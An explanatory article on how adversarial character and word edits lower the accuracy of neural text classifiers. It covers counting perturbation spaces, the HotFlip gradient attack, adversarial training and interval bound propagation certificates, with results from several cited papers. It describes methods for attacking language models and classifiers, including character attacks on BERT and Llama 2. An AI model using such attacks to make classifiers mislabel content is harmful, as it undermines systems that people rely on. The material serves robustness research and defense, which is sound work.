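# How the accuracy of word-level and character-level text classifiers falls as more edits are allowed

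## What is measured, and how the edited texts are counted

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Their developers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of unseen test texts that receive the right label. But a classifier can label a sentence correctly and still mislabel a copy with one typing error or one synonym in it, a change that a human reader would barely notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. They study this weakness by imagining an adversary who may change the text within stated rules and always picks the most harmful change. Accuracy falls as the rules permit more changes. How steeply it falls, and whether the fall can be measured exactly,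 depends a good deal on whether the adversary changes words or characters.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, report a classifier that correctly labelled the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." negative but switched to positive when "seen" became "sern", a typo that replaces e with the key next to it on an American keyboard. The sentence, including its odd spacing, comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews with human judgements of their sentiment. HotFlip, a standard automated attack, missed the error when applied to the same sentence. The researchers found it only when they ran the classifier on every typo their rules allowed.

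### The unit the model reads and the unit the adversary edits

A neural network computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into units and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. The example has eight units for a word-level model, counting "'ve" and the full stop, and 35 for a character-level model, counting spaces. Most modern language models use subword tokens instead. A tokenizer, a program that runs before the network, forms these by joining neighbouring characters, so a common word is often one token and a rare or misspelt word is often several.

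The adversary can edit characters or words, whichever unit the model reads. Changing "seen" to "sern" is one character edit. A character-level model then receives a sequence that differs in one place out of 35. A word-level model receives a different word, probably one missing from its vocabulary, and a subword model may receive two or three unfamiliar fragments in place of one familiar token. Changing "seen" to "watched" is one word edit, but it amounts to six character edits for a character-level model. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) deliberately use character edits against BERT and Llama 2, which both read subword tokens.

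A phrase such as "robust to two edits" has no meaning unless the unit is stated. In the same 2024 experiments, adversarial texts were generated against a BERT model that sorts news items by topic. Those from TextFooler, an attack that replaces whole words, were on average 53 character edits from the original, while those from the researchers' own character-level attack were fewer than four away.

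### Budgets and perturbation spaces

Here, an edit means substituting, inserting or deleting one word or character. The budget, written δ (k or r in some papers), is the largest number of edits the adversary may make to one text. The budget and the rules on which edits count determine the perturbation space, which is the set of all texts the adversary can reach, including the original.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, define the set of edited texts formally. A text x is a string over a finite alphabet of characters or words, and a perturbation space is a function R that maps x to a finite set of strings R(x). They build R from a list of pairs (T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ), where each T is one kind of edit and each δ is its budget, the maximum number of times it can be applied. If the only edit is deleting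 a stop word (a short function word such as "are" or "at") and the budget is one, the set for "They are at school" contains the original sentence, "They at school" and "They are school". A budget of two adds "They school". Edits may not overlap, so no part of the text changes twice.

The rules rest on the assumption that every text in the space deserves the same label as the original, which is only roughly true. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues compare "This film is good" with "This film is bad" and "This film is goodd". Changing "good" to "bad" is one word edit and reverses the meaning, while changing it to "goodd" is one character edit and preserves the meaning. Designers of word-level attacks therefore restrict substitutions to near-synonyms, with mixed success: the 2024 paper cites an attack whose creators found that 56.5% of its outputs changed the meaning of the sentence. Character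 edits are less likely to change the meaning, but they still can, since replacing one letter turns "not" into "now". A classifier that changes its answer on an edited text has therefore not always made a mistake, and the looser the rules, the more such cases the error count will include.

### Accuracy under edits

Clean accuracy is the share of unedited test texts that the classifier labels correctly; Huang and colleagues call it nominal accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is stricter. A test text counts only if the classifier f gives the right label to every member of its perturbation space. For N test texts xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

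worst-case accuracy at δ = (1/N) × the number of i for which f(z) = yᵢ for all z in R_δ(xᵢ)

A text counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the classifier labels every allowed edited copy correctly, so one error among a million copies rules it out. The direct way to measure this is to run the classifier on every copy. Zhang and colleagues call the result exhaustive accuracy, and Huang and colleagues call it oracle accuracy. When there are too many copies to check, researchers estimate worst-case accuracy with an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is attack accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular search for a harmful edit. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share for which a proof guarantees the right label on every allowed copy.

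The order of the three follows from the definitions. If a valid proof covers a text, the classifier is right on every edited copy, so the text also counts towards worst-case accuracy. If the classifier is right on every edited copy, no search can turn up a failure, so the text also counts towards attack accuracy. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

and attack accuracy in turn cannot exceed clean accuracy, provided that a text already misclassified counts as a failure. Some certificates rest on random sampling and hold only with high probability, in which case the left-hand inequality does too.

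Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measured all of these on the same models. The figures below are for a small character-level network, trained to make proofs possible, on AG News, a collection of news items on four topics. The adversary may insert, delete or substitute any character.

| Share of test texts (%) | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
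|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 62.20 | 46.47 |
| Exhaustive accuracy | 62.07 | ran out of time |
| Certified accuracy | 38.80 | 13.93 |

Clean accuracy was 74.80%. At one edit, the attack overstated worst-case accuracy by about a tenth of a point, and the proof understated it by 23 points. There is no exhaustive figure for two edits, so the true value is known only to be between 13.93% and 46.47%. The attack's small error at one edit does not establish that the true value at two edits is near the top of that range. The "sern" case shows that a search can miss an error only one letter away.

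Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the edit budget grows. Any text an adversary can reach with at most two edits can also be reached with at most three, so the spaces are nested, R₀(x) ⊆ R₁(x) ⊆ R₂(x) and so on, and a text that fails at one budget fails at every larger one. The robust radius of a correctly classified text is the largest δ at which the classifier labels every text in R_δ(x) correctly. Worst-case accuracy at δ is then the share of texts whose robust radius is at least δ, and the drop from δ to δ + 1 is the share whose radius is exactly δ. In the AG News example, accuracy falls from 74.80% with no edits to 62.07% with one, so 12.73% of test texts have a robust radius of zero, meaning that the classifier labels them correctly but a single character edit can make it wrong.

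Attack accuracy has no comparable guarantee of following the true curve. In Huang and colleagues' word-level experiments, it flattened as more edits were allowed, while exhaustive testing kept finding new failures. A flat attack curve may mean that the remaining texts are robust, or only that the search has stopped finding edits that cause errors.

The certified radius is the largest budget for which a method can prove that the prediction on a given text stays the same. For a correctly classified text, it is a lower limit on the robust radius, and an error found by an attack sets an upper limit. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, similarly bound the maximal safe radius, which is the distance in the embedding space from a text to the nearest point where the predicted category changes. Computing it exactly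 is NP-hard and impractical for networks of realistic size, so they prove a lower limit and search for an upper one. This radius does not count edits, but for some film reviews the lower limit exceeded the full width of the embedding space, which proves that no single-word replacement could change the prediction.

### Counting substitutions

Whether exhaustive testing is feasible depends on the size of the perturbation space. Substitutions are the easiest case because they leave the length of the text alone. Suppose a text has n positions that the adversary may change, with exactly one permitted alternative at each. An edited text is then fully described by the set of positions changed. There are C(n, i) ways to choose i positions out of n, where C(n, i) = n! / (i!(n − i)!), so a budget of δ gives

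|R_δ(x)| = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, δ)

The term C(n, 0) = 1 is the original text.

Huang and colleagues simulate a typo by replacing a letter with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. "You 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters, so one typo gives 26 edited texts, two give C(26, 2) = 325, and three give C(26, 3) = 2,600. With up to three typos, the adversary can produce 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 edited versions of this eight-word sentence, which a computer can check quickly. For the longest text in the same test set, the total is 1,436,026.

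Usually the number of alternatives varies. A key in the middle of the keyboard has more neighbours than one at the edge, and "good" has more synonyms than "seven". Write s_j for the number of alternatives at position j. Once the adversary has settled on a set J of positions to change, it can fill them in as many ways as the product of the s_j over J. The total is the sum of these products over every set of at most δ positions:

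|R_δ(x)| = Σ over all J with |J| ≤ δ of Π over j in J of s_j

An empty J contributes 1, which counts the original text. If every position has the same number s of alternatives, the sum simplifies to C(n, 0) + C(n, 1)·s + C(n, 2)·s² + … + C(n, δ)·s^δ.

The edited texts can be counted without listing them, by going through the positions one at a time and keeping a tally for each number of edits. The number of ways to make i edits among the first j positions equals the number of ways to make i edits among the first j − 1, plus s_j (the number of possible edits at position j) times the number of ways to make i − 1 edits among those j − 1 positions. This takes a few thousand additions and multiplications, even when there are too many texts for any computer to list. Running the classifier on each text would take far more computation.

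### Insertions, deletions and the Levenshtein distance

Real typing errors also include missing and extra letters. The usual measure that covers them is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are each at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2. The edits here are to characters, but the same definition works for words. A simple algorithm for the distance compares the first characters of the two texts. If they match, it drops both and continues with the rest. If they differ, it tries a deletion, an insertion and a substitution at that point, takes whichever leaves the smallest remaining distance, and adds one.

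*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that this distance is a metric. It is zero only for identical texts, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through an intermediate text is never shorter than going direct. Because of the triangle inequality, a proof that covers everything within two edits of a text also covers everything within one edit of each text that is one edit away from it.

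The perturbation space is now the Levenshtein neighbourhood of the text, all strings at distance δ or less. Its exact size is awkward to compute, because different edits can produce the same string: deleting either l from "Hello" gives "Helo". Abad Rocamora and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, prove limits instead. For a text of length L and an alphabet of A characters, with A greater than one, the size lies between

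(A^(δ+1) − 1) / (A − 1) and [(A + 1)(2(L + δ) − 1)]^δ

The upper limit comes from placing a blank marker in every gap between characters and at both ends of the text, which makes 2L + 1 slots. Each edit then writes one symbol into one slot. Writing a character over a blank is an insertion, writing a blank over a character is a deletion, and writing one character over another is a substitution. With A possible characters plus the blank, one edit has at most (A + 1)(2L + 1) outcomes. Repeating this step δ times, on a text that may grow up to one character longer with each edit, gives the formula. The lower limit counts only the texts made by adding up to δ characters at the front, which are all different from one another, so it does not depend on L.

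The film-review sentence has 35 characters, and the researchers' alphabet for SST has 55. At a budget of one, the lower limit is 56 and the upper limit is 56 × 71 = 3,976. The exact count is 3,869, made up of the original, 35 × 54 = 1,890 substitutions, 1,945 distinct insertions and 33 distinct deletions (not 35, because of the double letters in "seen" and "million"). One unrestricted character edit therefore gives the adversary more options than three keyboard typos did. The upper limit is about 16.7 million at a budget of two and about 74 billion at three. Both figures are above the true count because they include duplicates.

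### What makes a space grow

A perturbation space can grow in several ways, which reports of robustness do not always distinguish. Each row below changes one thing about the earlier example, which had 2,951 edited texts.

| Change to the rules or the text | Edited texts |
|---|---|
| None: 26 letters, one alternative each, up to three typos | 2,951 |
| Budget of four typos instead of three | 17,901 |
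| Two alternatives per letter instead of one | 22,152 |
| 52 letters instead of 26 | 23,478 |
| Any of the 25 other letters as an alternative | 40,828,775 |

When the budget δ is small compared with the length of the text, most of the edited texts use all δ edits, and there are roughly (n·s)^δ / δ! of them. With a budget of three, doubling either the length n or the number of alternatives s therefore multiplies the number of edited texts by about eight. Each extra edit multiplies that number by a factor that rises with length.

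When each kind of edit has its own budget and the edits fall in different places, the numbers of choices multiply. Zhang and colleagues give the example "This house is nice", where two spellings of "house" and three ways to say "nice" make six sentences. For a text of 56 words, they count at most 68,002 variants when the adversary may delete up to four stop words and replace up to two words with a synonym. For a news item of 300 characters, up to four deleted characters and two keyboard typos yield 7,499,469 variants even if all the edits must fall within the first 30 characters. If the edits may fall anywhere in the item, the count is 20,252,321,116 with only one typo. Allowing a wider range of edits can also greatly increase the count under the same budget. In the 2025 paper by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, replacing the keyboard rule with all single-character edits raised the largest one-edit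 space from 206 texts to 33,742 on SST and from 722 to 85,686 on AG News.

Word edits produce fewer variants than character edits in these comparisons mostly because the rules for word edits are stricter. Zhang and colleagues allow only five stop words to be deleted, and each word can be replaced only by its closest synonym, if it has one. This leaves the adversary one option or none at most positions in a sentence. If any word in a vocabulary of 50,000 could replace any other, the eight-unit example would have about 400,000 variants at a budget of one, a hundred times as many as under free character edits. Nobody sets the rules that way because nearly all of those variants would mean something else. A character-level adversary can change almost any position without destroying the meaning, and a text has several times as many characters as words.

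The edit budget also keeps word-level spaces small. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) removes it. The adversary may replace every word of a text at once, each with one of at most eight similar words, subject to a check that the result remains plausible English. The permitted substitutes are based on the original text. If the adversary could also replace the substitutes, each change would alter which others were available, and the meaning could drift step by step. Because the options are fixed in advance, the size of the space is the product of (1 + s_j) over all the words, where s_j is the number of substitutes permitted for word j.

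Jia and colleagues applied this to IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews that average about 231 words, according to La Malfa and colleagues. If each of 231 words had one alternative, a budget of three would allow about two million edited texts, which would be laborious but possible to test. Without a budget there would be 2²³¹, or roughly 3 × 10⁶⁹. In practice many words have no acceptable substitute, and the median review in the experiment had 10³¹ variants. A review reaches that number with 103 words that have one alternative each, or with 33 that have eight each. Testing them all at a million classifications per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. The review with the most variants had 10²⁷¹. Jia and colleagues therefore give no exhaustive accuracy for these reviews, and instead report attack accuracy as an upper bound on it and certified accuracy as a lower bound.

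## Testing every allowed edit on sentiment and news classifiers

Exhaustive testing is possible when the rules permit few alternatives and few edits per text. Huang and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind designed their 2019 experiment this way and ran their classifiers on every text the rules allowed. This gave them the exact worst-case accuracy of a word-level and a character-level classifier on the same film-review sentences, and of a character-level classifier on news items. The networks were small even for 2019, so the percentages are now only of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it compares the worst-case accuracy estimated by a standard attack with the exact value.

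### The models and the permitted edits

Each classifier is a convolutional network with one convolutional layer, which slides a narrow window along the text and computes 100 numbers at each position. The network averages these numbers over neighbouring positions and turns the result into a score for each label. The window covers five words in the SST word model, five characters in the SST character model and ten characters in the AG News model, which also has two more layers before the output. The word model uses GloVe, a published set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, which stay fixed during training. The character models start with random embeddings of 150 numbers per character and adjust them during training.

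SST supplied 1,821 test sentences with two possible labels, and AG News supplied 7,600 test items with four. Huang and colleagues kept the networks shallow to make proofs about them easier, but the networks' accuracy on unedited text matched published results of the time.

A word edit replaces a word with a synonym from the paraphrase database PPDB that has the same part of speech. A character edit is the keyboard typo described earlier, and each character has only one possible replacement. Edits cannot insert or delete words or characters. Training on edited texts used a budget of three edits, and the tests used budgets from one to six.

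The typo rule allows only one neighbouring key to replace each letter, though most keys have several neighbours. A rule that allowed any neighbouring key, or any letter at all, would permit all of the same texts and many more. The exhaustive accuracies below are therefore upper limits on what the same character models would score under such a rule.

### Where enumeration stopped

The largest perturbation space in each test set determines the most runs of the classifier that a single text can require.

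| Largest space in the test set | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News characters | 722 | 260,282 | not enumerated |

The character figures are the binomial sums for a text with one alternative at each position, counting the original. For SST the number of positions is 205:

1 + 205 = 206

206 + C(205, 2) = 206 + 20,910 = 21,116

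21,116 + C(205, 3) = 21,116 + 1,414,910 = 1,436,026

Allowing a fourth edit would add C(205, 4) = 71,452,955 texts, for a total of about 72.9 million. The AG News figures are consistent with 721 positions, which give 1 unedited text, 721 texts with one edit and 259,560 with two, or 260,282 in all. Allowing a third edit would add 62,207,880 texts, for a total of about 62.5 million.

The word-level figures do not follow this pattern. If 48 different words had one synonym each, allowing up to two edits would give 1,177 texts, but the largest two-edit space has only 674. Some words must therefore have several synonyms, and because only one synonym can replace a word at a time, the number of texts grows more slowly.

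Huang and colleagues could enumerate every combination of up to five word edits on SST, three character edits on SST and two character edits on AG News. One more edit would have made the largest set of edited versions for any one text about 51 times bigger for SST characters and 240 times bigger for AG News. Most texts are shorter and have far fewer versions, but a few long texts account for much of the computation. Testing also takes longer when the classifier is more robust, because the search can stop at the first error on a text but must run the classifier on every version of a text that passes.

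### How HotFlip searches

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, designed an attack that avoids most of these runs. It requires full access to the network. At each position, the input is a list with one entry per character of the alphabet, all zeros except for a 1 that marks the character present. The attacker runs the network once to obtain the loss J, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. A backward pass through the network then gives the slope of J with respect to every entry in every list. Replacing character a with character b at position i takes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

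∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

HotFlip picks the position and character that make this value largest. For the 35-character sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." and SST's 55-character alphabet, one forward and one backward pass replace 1,890 separate runs.

HotFlip's estimate of how a substitution changes the loss would be exact if the loss were a linear function of the input. In a neural network, the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing the letter e with r is not a small change. HotFlip can therefore rank a harmless substitution above a harmful one.

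To make several edits, the attack uses a beam search. It keeps the b most promising edited texts, recalculates the slopes for each, adds one more edit and again keeps the best b. A budget of r edits takes roughly b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying every substitution at every step would multiply that by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. The beam search can miss two edits that do harm only in combination, because each may look useless alone and never enter the beam.

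Even so, the attack was very effective against the larger character-level AG News classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it for. With a beam size of ten and up to a tenth of the characters changed, it made the classifier mislabel more than nine items in ten with at least 90% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved one item, about the township of Soweto, from "World" to "Sci/Tech". The edits barely affected human readers' median accuracy, which was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on edited ones.

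The same researchers also tried HotFlip on a word-level SST classifier. To preserve the meaning, they required each replacement to have a similar embedding to the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace stop words. Under these constraints, the attack succeeded with one or two substitutions on only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

### Training on edited texts

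Training adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss on labelled examples. In normal training, all of the examples are unedited. Huang and colleagues compared this with two methods that add an edited copy z of each training text x and give the two equal weight:

training loss = 0.5 × loss(x) + 0.5 × loss(z)

In data augmentation, z is a random choice from the perturbation space. In adversarial training, z is the most harmful text HotFlip can find within the budget. Ideally z would be the most harmful text in the whole space, but HotFlip may miss it, so the loss that training reduces can be well below the true worst-case loss.

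Ebrahimi and colleagues had already run into a version of this problem. To save time, they chose all the training edits from a single backward pass, but they tested the model with the full beam search. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. They attributed the remaining failures mainly to the beam search being stronger than the method used in training. Training on random substitutions lowered the success rate only to 95.63%.

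### Clean, attack and exhaustive accuracy

Huang and colleagues report the following percentages with up to three edits allowed on SST and up to two on AG News. The attack is always HotFlip, restricted to the permitted edits.

| Classifier | Training | Clean | Attack | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters | Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| SST characters | Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
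| SST characters | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| SST words | Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| SST words | Data augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| SST words | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| AG News characters | Normal | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| AG News characters | Data augmentation | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| AG News characters | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |

With normal training, allowing three synonym substitutions lowered the word model's accuracy by 15 points, and allowing three typos lowered the character model's by 69.5. The character model classified only about 188 of the 1,821 test sentences correctly under every allowed combination of typos. Data augmentation raised this measure, called exhaustive accuracy, by 3.4 points. The small gain is unsurprising because a long sentence has over a million variants and training uses one at a time. On AG News, the gain was 6.9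 points. Adversarial training gave the highest exhaustive accuracy of the three methods on every classifier, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. However, some of the word-level differences are small, and a difference of one or two points on 1,821 sentences could be due to chance.

Worst-case accuracy can fall to 10.3% on a task with two labels, well below the 50% expected from guessing once per text, because a text counts as correct only if the classifier labels every variant of it correctly. Suppose that each of the 2,951 variants of "you 've seen them a million times ." independently had a 99.9% chance of the right label. All of them would be right only about 5% of the time. Errors on similar texts are not independent, but the example shows that a classifier can score 10.3% and still label most misspelt sentences correctly. A useless classifier that always answered "positive" would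 beat the character model on this measure, because no edit could change its answer and its accuracy would stay at about 50% at every budget.

### Why the attack figure misleads after adversarial training

After adversarial training, the character-level SST classifier was 25.8% accurate when every allowed edit was tested. Testing with HotFlip alone would suggest that the training had nearly solved the problem, because accuracy under that attack was 74.9%, only four points below clean accuracy. For about 890 sentences, HotFlip found no harmful edit although at least one existed.

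Some of these misses involved only a single edit. Changing "Choose your reaction" to "choose tour reaction" in a sentence that the model labelled positive switched the predicted label to negative. A word-level model made the same switch when "provides" became "gives" at the end of a favourable sentence. Testing all possible single edits takes at most 206 runs for any SST sentence.

The normally trained character model's accuracy was 26.2 points higher under the HotFlip attack than under exhaustive testing of every allowed edit. Adversarial training raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38.4 points but exhaustive accuracy by only 15.5, so the gap grew to 49.1 points. Data augmentation serves as a rough control because it trains on edited texts without using HotFlip. It left the gap nearly unchanged, at 24.1 points. This suggests that the gap grew under adversarial training because the model was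 trained against the same attack later used to measure its accuracy.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes one way this can happen in image classifiers trained against attacks that take a single step along the slope of the loss. Such training can succeed by making the classifier robust, or by changing the shape of the loss so that the slope no longer points towards harmful inputs. In the second case, the attack performs worse but the harmful inputs remain. The paper's experiments support this account, because the attack produced images that even undefended models classified easily when it was run on the adversarially trained models.

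Each step of HotFlip relies on the same kind of linear estimate, so the explanation fits the SST result. A simpler explanation also fits: the character model may have become robust to the sort of typo that HotFlip tends to choose but stayed vulnerable to others. A test that Huang and colleagues do not report could help distinguish the two, by giving a normally trained model the texts that HotFlip produces against the adversarially trained one. If those texts were harmless there too, the problem would be the slopes that HotFlip uses to choose edits.

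Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the same SST character network against other edits. With one keyboard typo and one inserted character allowed, HotFlip training raised attack accuracy from 51.0% to 70.4% but exhaustive accuracy only from 24.4% to 33.4%. The gap was much smaller on AG News, where exhaustive accuracy after HotFlip training was between 82.6% and 84.9%, at most 3.3 points below attack accuracy, although the edits had to fall within the first 30 or 35 characters. Adversarial training can therefore make a classifier more robust, but attack accuracy is not a reliable measure of how much.

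A search that depends less on gradients is harder to mislead. HotFlip's character gradients exist only for models that read characters, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) could not use them on BERT. Their attack puts a space at each position in turn and measures how the loss changes, then tries every character at the 20 most sensitive positions. For single edits on SST, testing more than 20 positions gained little. Training BERT against this attack cut the attack's one-edit success rate from 64.02% to 20.34%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.43% to 87.20%.

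The character-level training did not protect against a word-replacement attack, which succeeded about 95% of the time both before and after it. Training against word replacements lowered that rate to 71.36%, but single-character edits then succeeded 67.34% of the time, slightly more often than before.

### The curves as the budget grows

Huang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the edit budget for each training method. Accuracy under attack and accuracy under exhaustive testing both fall as the budget rises. The attack curves run to six edits, while the exhaustive curves end where enumeration became too slow. The exhaustive curves therefore have three points after the clean accuracy for character edits on SST, and two for AG News.

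The normally trained SST character model loses an average of 23 points per edit over the first three edits. Its accuracy is then only 10.3%, so its true curve must level off. The word model loses an average of five points per edit over the same range, and its accuracy could still fall much further. Its attack curve, mentioned earlier, flattens because of the limits of the search.

### Does the size of the space cause the loss?

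At a budget of three, the largest SST character space is 280 times the size of the largest word space, and the character model loses more than four times as many points. Huang and colleagues point out that the larger space also goes with a wider gap between attack and exhaustive accuracy. For a single classifier, the size of the space partly explains the loss, since adding texts can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. Comparing two classifiers with different spaces gives much weaker evidence that size explains the loss.

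The two SST models are tested on different numbers of texts, but they also differ in clean accuracy, embeddings and the type of edit allowed. Clean accuracy is 84.8% for the word model and 79.8% for the character model. The word model uses fixed embeddings derived from a large body of other text, in which words with similar uses tend to have similar numbers. The character model learns its embeddings from the film reviews alone, and the task doesn't train it to give keyboard neighbours such as e and r similar embeddings. A synonym is a real word with roughly the same meaning as the original, whereas a typo usually produces a string that is rare or absent in the model's training data.

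Ebrahimi and colleagues examined how misspellings affect their own character-level network, which builds a representation of each word from its letters. After one edit, a word's representation was often closest to those of unrelated words. "Local" misspelt as "loral" was close to "moral" and "coral", and "talk" misspelt as "taln" was close to "tale" and "talent". They argue that character-level models are more fragile because they give every possible string its own representation, which makes the space dense.

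The word model is more robust than the character model, even though a word edit affects a much larger share of the network's computation. In "you 've seen them a million times .", a five-word window has four possible positions, and replacing "seen" affects three of them. A five-character window has 31 positions, and the typo "sern" affects five. The share affected therefore does not explain the difference in robustness, which probably depends more on how much an edit changes the values the network computes.

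One of Huang and colleagues' experiments supports this. They repeated the word-level tests with GloVe embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. The permitted edits stayed the same, so the sizes of the spaces did too, but exhaustive accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell slightly. Training can matter even more than embeddings. Under the same typos, an SST character model had 73.1% exhaustive accuracy when trained with interval bound propagation, compared with 10.3% when trained normally.

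AG News also gives some evidence against size as the cause, though the comparison is limited. The normally trained AG News model keeps 65.1% at two edits, while the SST character model keeps 10.3% at three, even though the largest AG News space is bigger than the SST character space at any given budget (260,282 texts against 21,116 at two edits). The comparison is limited because the two results use different budgets, and the SST space at three edits is larger than the AG News space at two.

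The news and SST datasets also differ in text length and task. Two edits change less than 0.3% of the 721 replaceable characters in the longest news item, while three edits change about 1.5% of the 205 in the longest SST sentence. A news item probably contains several words that indicate its topic, whereas the sentiment of a short sentence may depend on one adjective. Abad Rocamora and colleagues examined text length again in 2025, with edits that include insertions and deletions.

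Zhang and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they changed the permitted edits while keeping the classifier the same. Their normally trained SST word model had a clean accuracy of 82.4%. Its exhaustive accuracy was 64.4% when the adversary could delete up to two stop words and replace up to two words with synonyms, 47.9% when the adversary could duplicate up to two words instead of deleting any, and 42.4% when all three kinds of edit were allowed. Their normally trained AG News character model kept an accuracy between 59.0% and 62.5% under several combinations of up to four typos near the start of the text. Word-level models are therefore not always more robust than character-level models, and robustness depends heavily on which edits are allowed.

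They also raised the number of allowed duplications or synonyms from one to four, varying one at a time, on word models trained to resist up to two of each. For the most robust model, exhaustive accuracy fell by 11.4 points with more duplications and by 1.9 points with more synonyms. Models trained with other methods lost more in both cases, and duplications always did more damage than synonyms. Repeating a word, unlike replacing it with a synonym, lengthens the text and shifts everything after it. It also creates more variants, since any word can be repeated but only some have a permitted synonym, so the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the kind of edit from the effect of the number of variants.

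## Bounding the worst case without testing every edit

Huang and colleagues avoided testing every edit by using interval bound propagation (IBP). Researchers had already used IBP on image classifiers, and two groups adapted it to text in 2019. It encloses all the edited texts in one region of embedding space and calculates lower and upper limits on every number the network could produce for a point in that region. If these limits show that the correct label scores highest throughout the region, no allowed edit can change the prediction, and the text counts towards certified accuracy. A text that fails this check may still withstand every allowed edit, because the region also contains points that don't correspond to any text.

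### From single edits to a region

A network receives a sentence as the embeddings of its words or characters, placed end to end. The SST word model uses 300 numbers per word, so an eight-word sentence is one point, x₀, in a space of 2,400 dimensions. The M permitted single edits give the points p₁ to p_M, each of which differs from x₀ only in the coordinates of the edited word. For a budget of one edit, Huang and colleagues take the convex hull of these M + 1 points, the set of all their weighted averages, and call it a simplex.

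For larger budgets, a hull around every edited text would have far too many corners. They therefore keep the single edits and stretch each one away from the original by a factor of δ, so that p_m becomes x₀ + δ(p_m − x₀). The stretched region contains every text with δ substitutions at different positions. Each substitution moves only its own coordinates, so the moves add up, and the resulting text is the average of δ stretched corners:

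x₀ + Σ (p_m − x₀) = (1/δ) × Σ [x₀ + δ(p_m − x₀)], with both sums over the δ substitutions made

If the adversary makes fewer than δ substitutions, x₀ fills the remaining places in the average. The number of corners is M + 1 for any budget δ. For the longest SST sentence, 206 corners enclose all 1,436,026 texts with up to three typos.

A simpler region would be a box running from the lowest to the highest value that any single edit gives each coordinate. But this box also contains the text in which every symbol has changed at once, so it would not enforce the edit budget.

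### The limits, layer by layer

The first layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies an activation function to each. The smallest and largest values of a weighted sum over a convex hull occur at the hull's corners. The activation function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it never reverses the order of two values. Computing the first layer at each corner therefore gives the smallest and largest value of every unit.

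From the second layer on, the calculation uses only these intervals. Suppose a unit adds a constant c to a sum of inputs h_j with weights w_j, and the interval for h_j has midpoint m_j and half-width r_j. The limits on the result are

Σ w_j m_j + c ± Σ |w_j| r_j

This formula gives the upper limit by pairing positive weights with the highest inputs and negative weights with the lowest. For ReLU, the new limits are the ReLU of the old ones. The text is certified if, at the output, the lower limit on the correct label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score.

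After the first layer, computing the lower and upper limits takes about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network, one for each. The amount of work does not depend on the budget, because δ only changes how far the corners lie from x₀.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the text is "superb film" and each word's embedding is a single number, 2.0 for "superb" and 1.0 for "film". The adversary may replace "superb" with "great" (1.6) and "film" with "movie" (1.4). The original text is the point (2.0, 1.0), and making only one of the replacements gives (1.6, 1.0) or (2.0, 1.4).

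The network has two hidden units, a = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) and b = ReLU(z₁ − z₂ − 0.4), where z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings of the two words. The positive score is a, and the negative score is 0.5a − b + 1. For "superb film", a is 3.0 and b is 0.6, so the positive score is 3.0, the negative score is 1.9, and the network predicts "positive".

At δ = 1, a is 3.0, 2.6 and 3.4 at the three corners, and b is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At δ = 2, stretching moves the edited corners to (1.2, 1.0) and (2.0, 1.8). The double edit "great movie", at (1.6, 1.4), lies halfway between them. At both stretched corners, b is −0.2 before ReLU and 0 after it. The rules for the scores then give the following limits.

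| | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit a | 2.6 to 3.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| Unit b | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Positive score | 2.6 to 3.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| Negative score | 1.7 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Lead that IBP guarantees | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Smallest lead on any real text | 0.5 | 0.5 |

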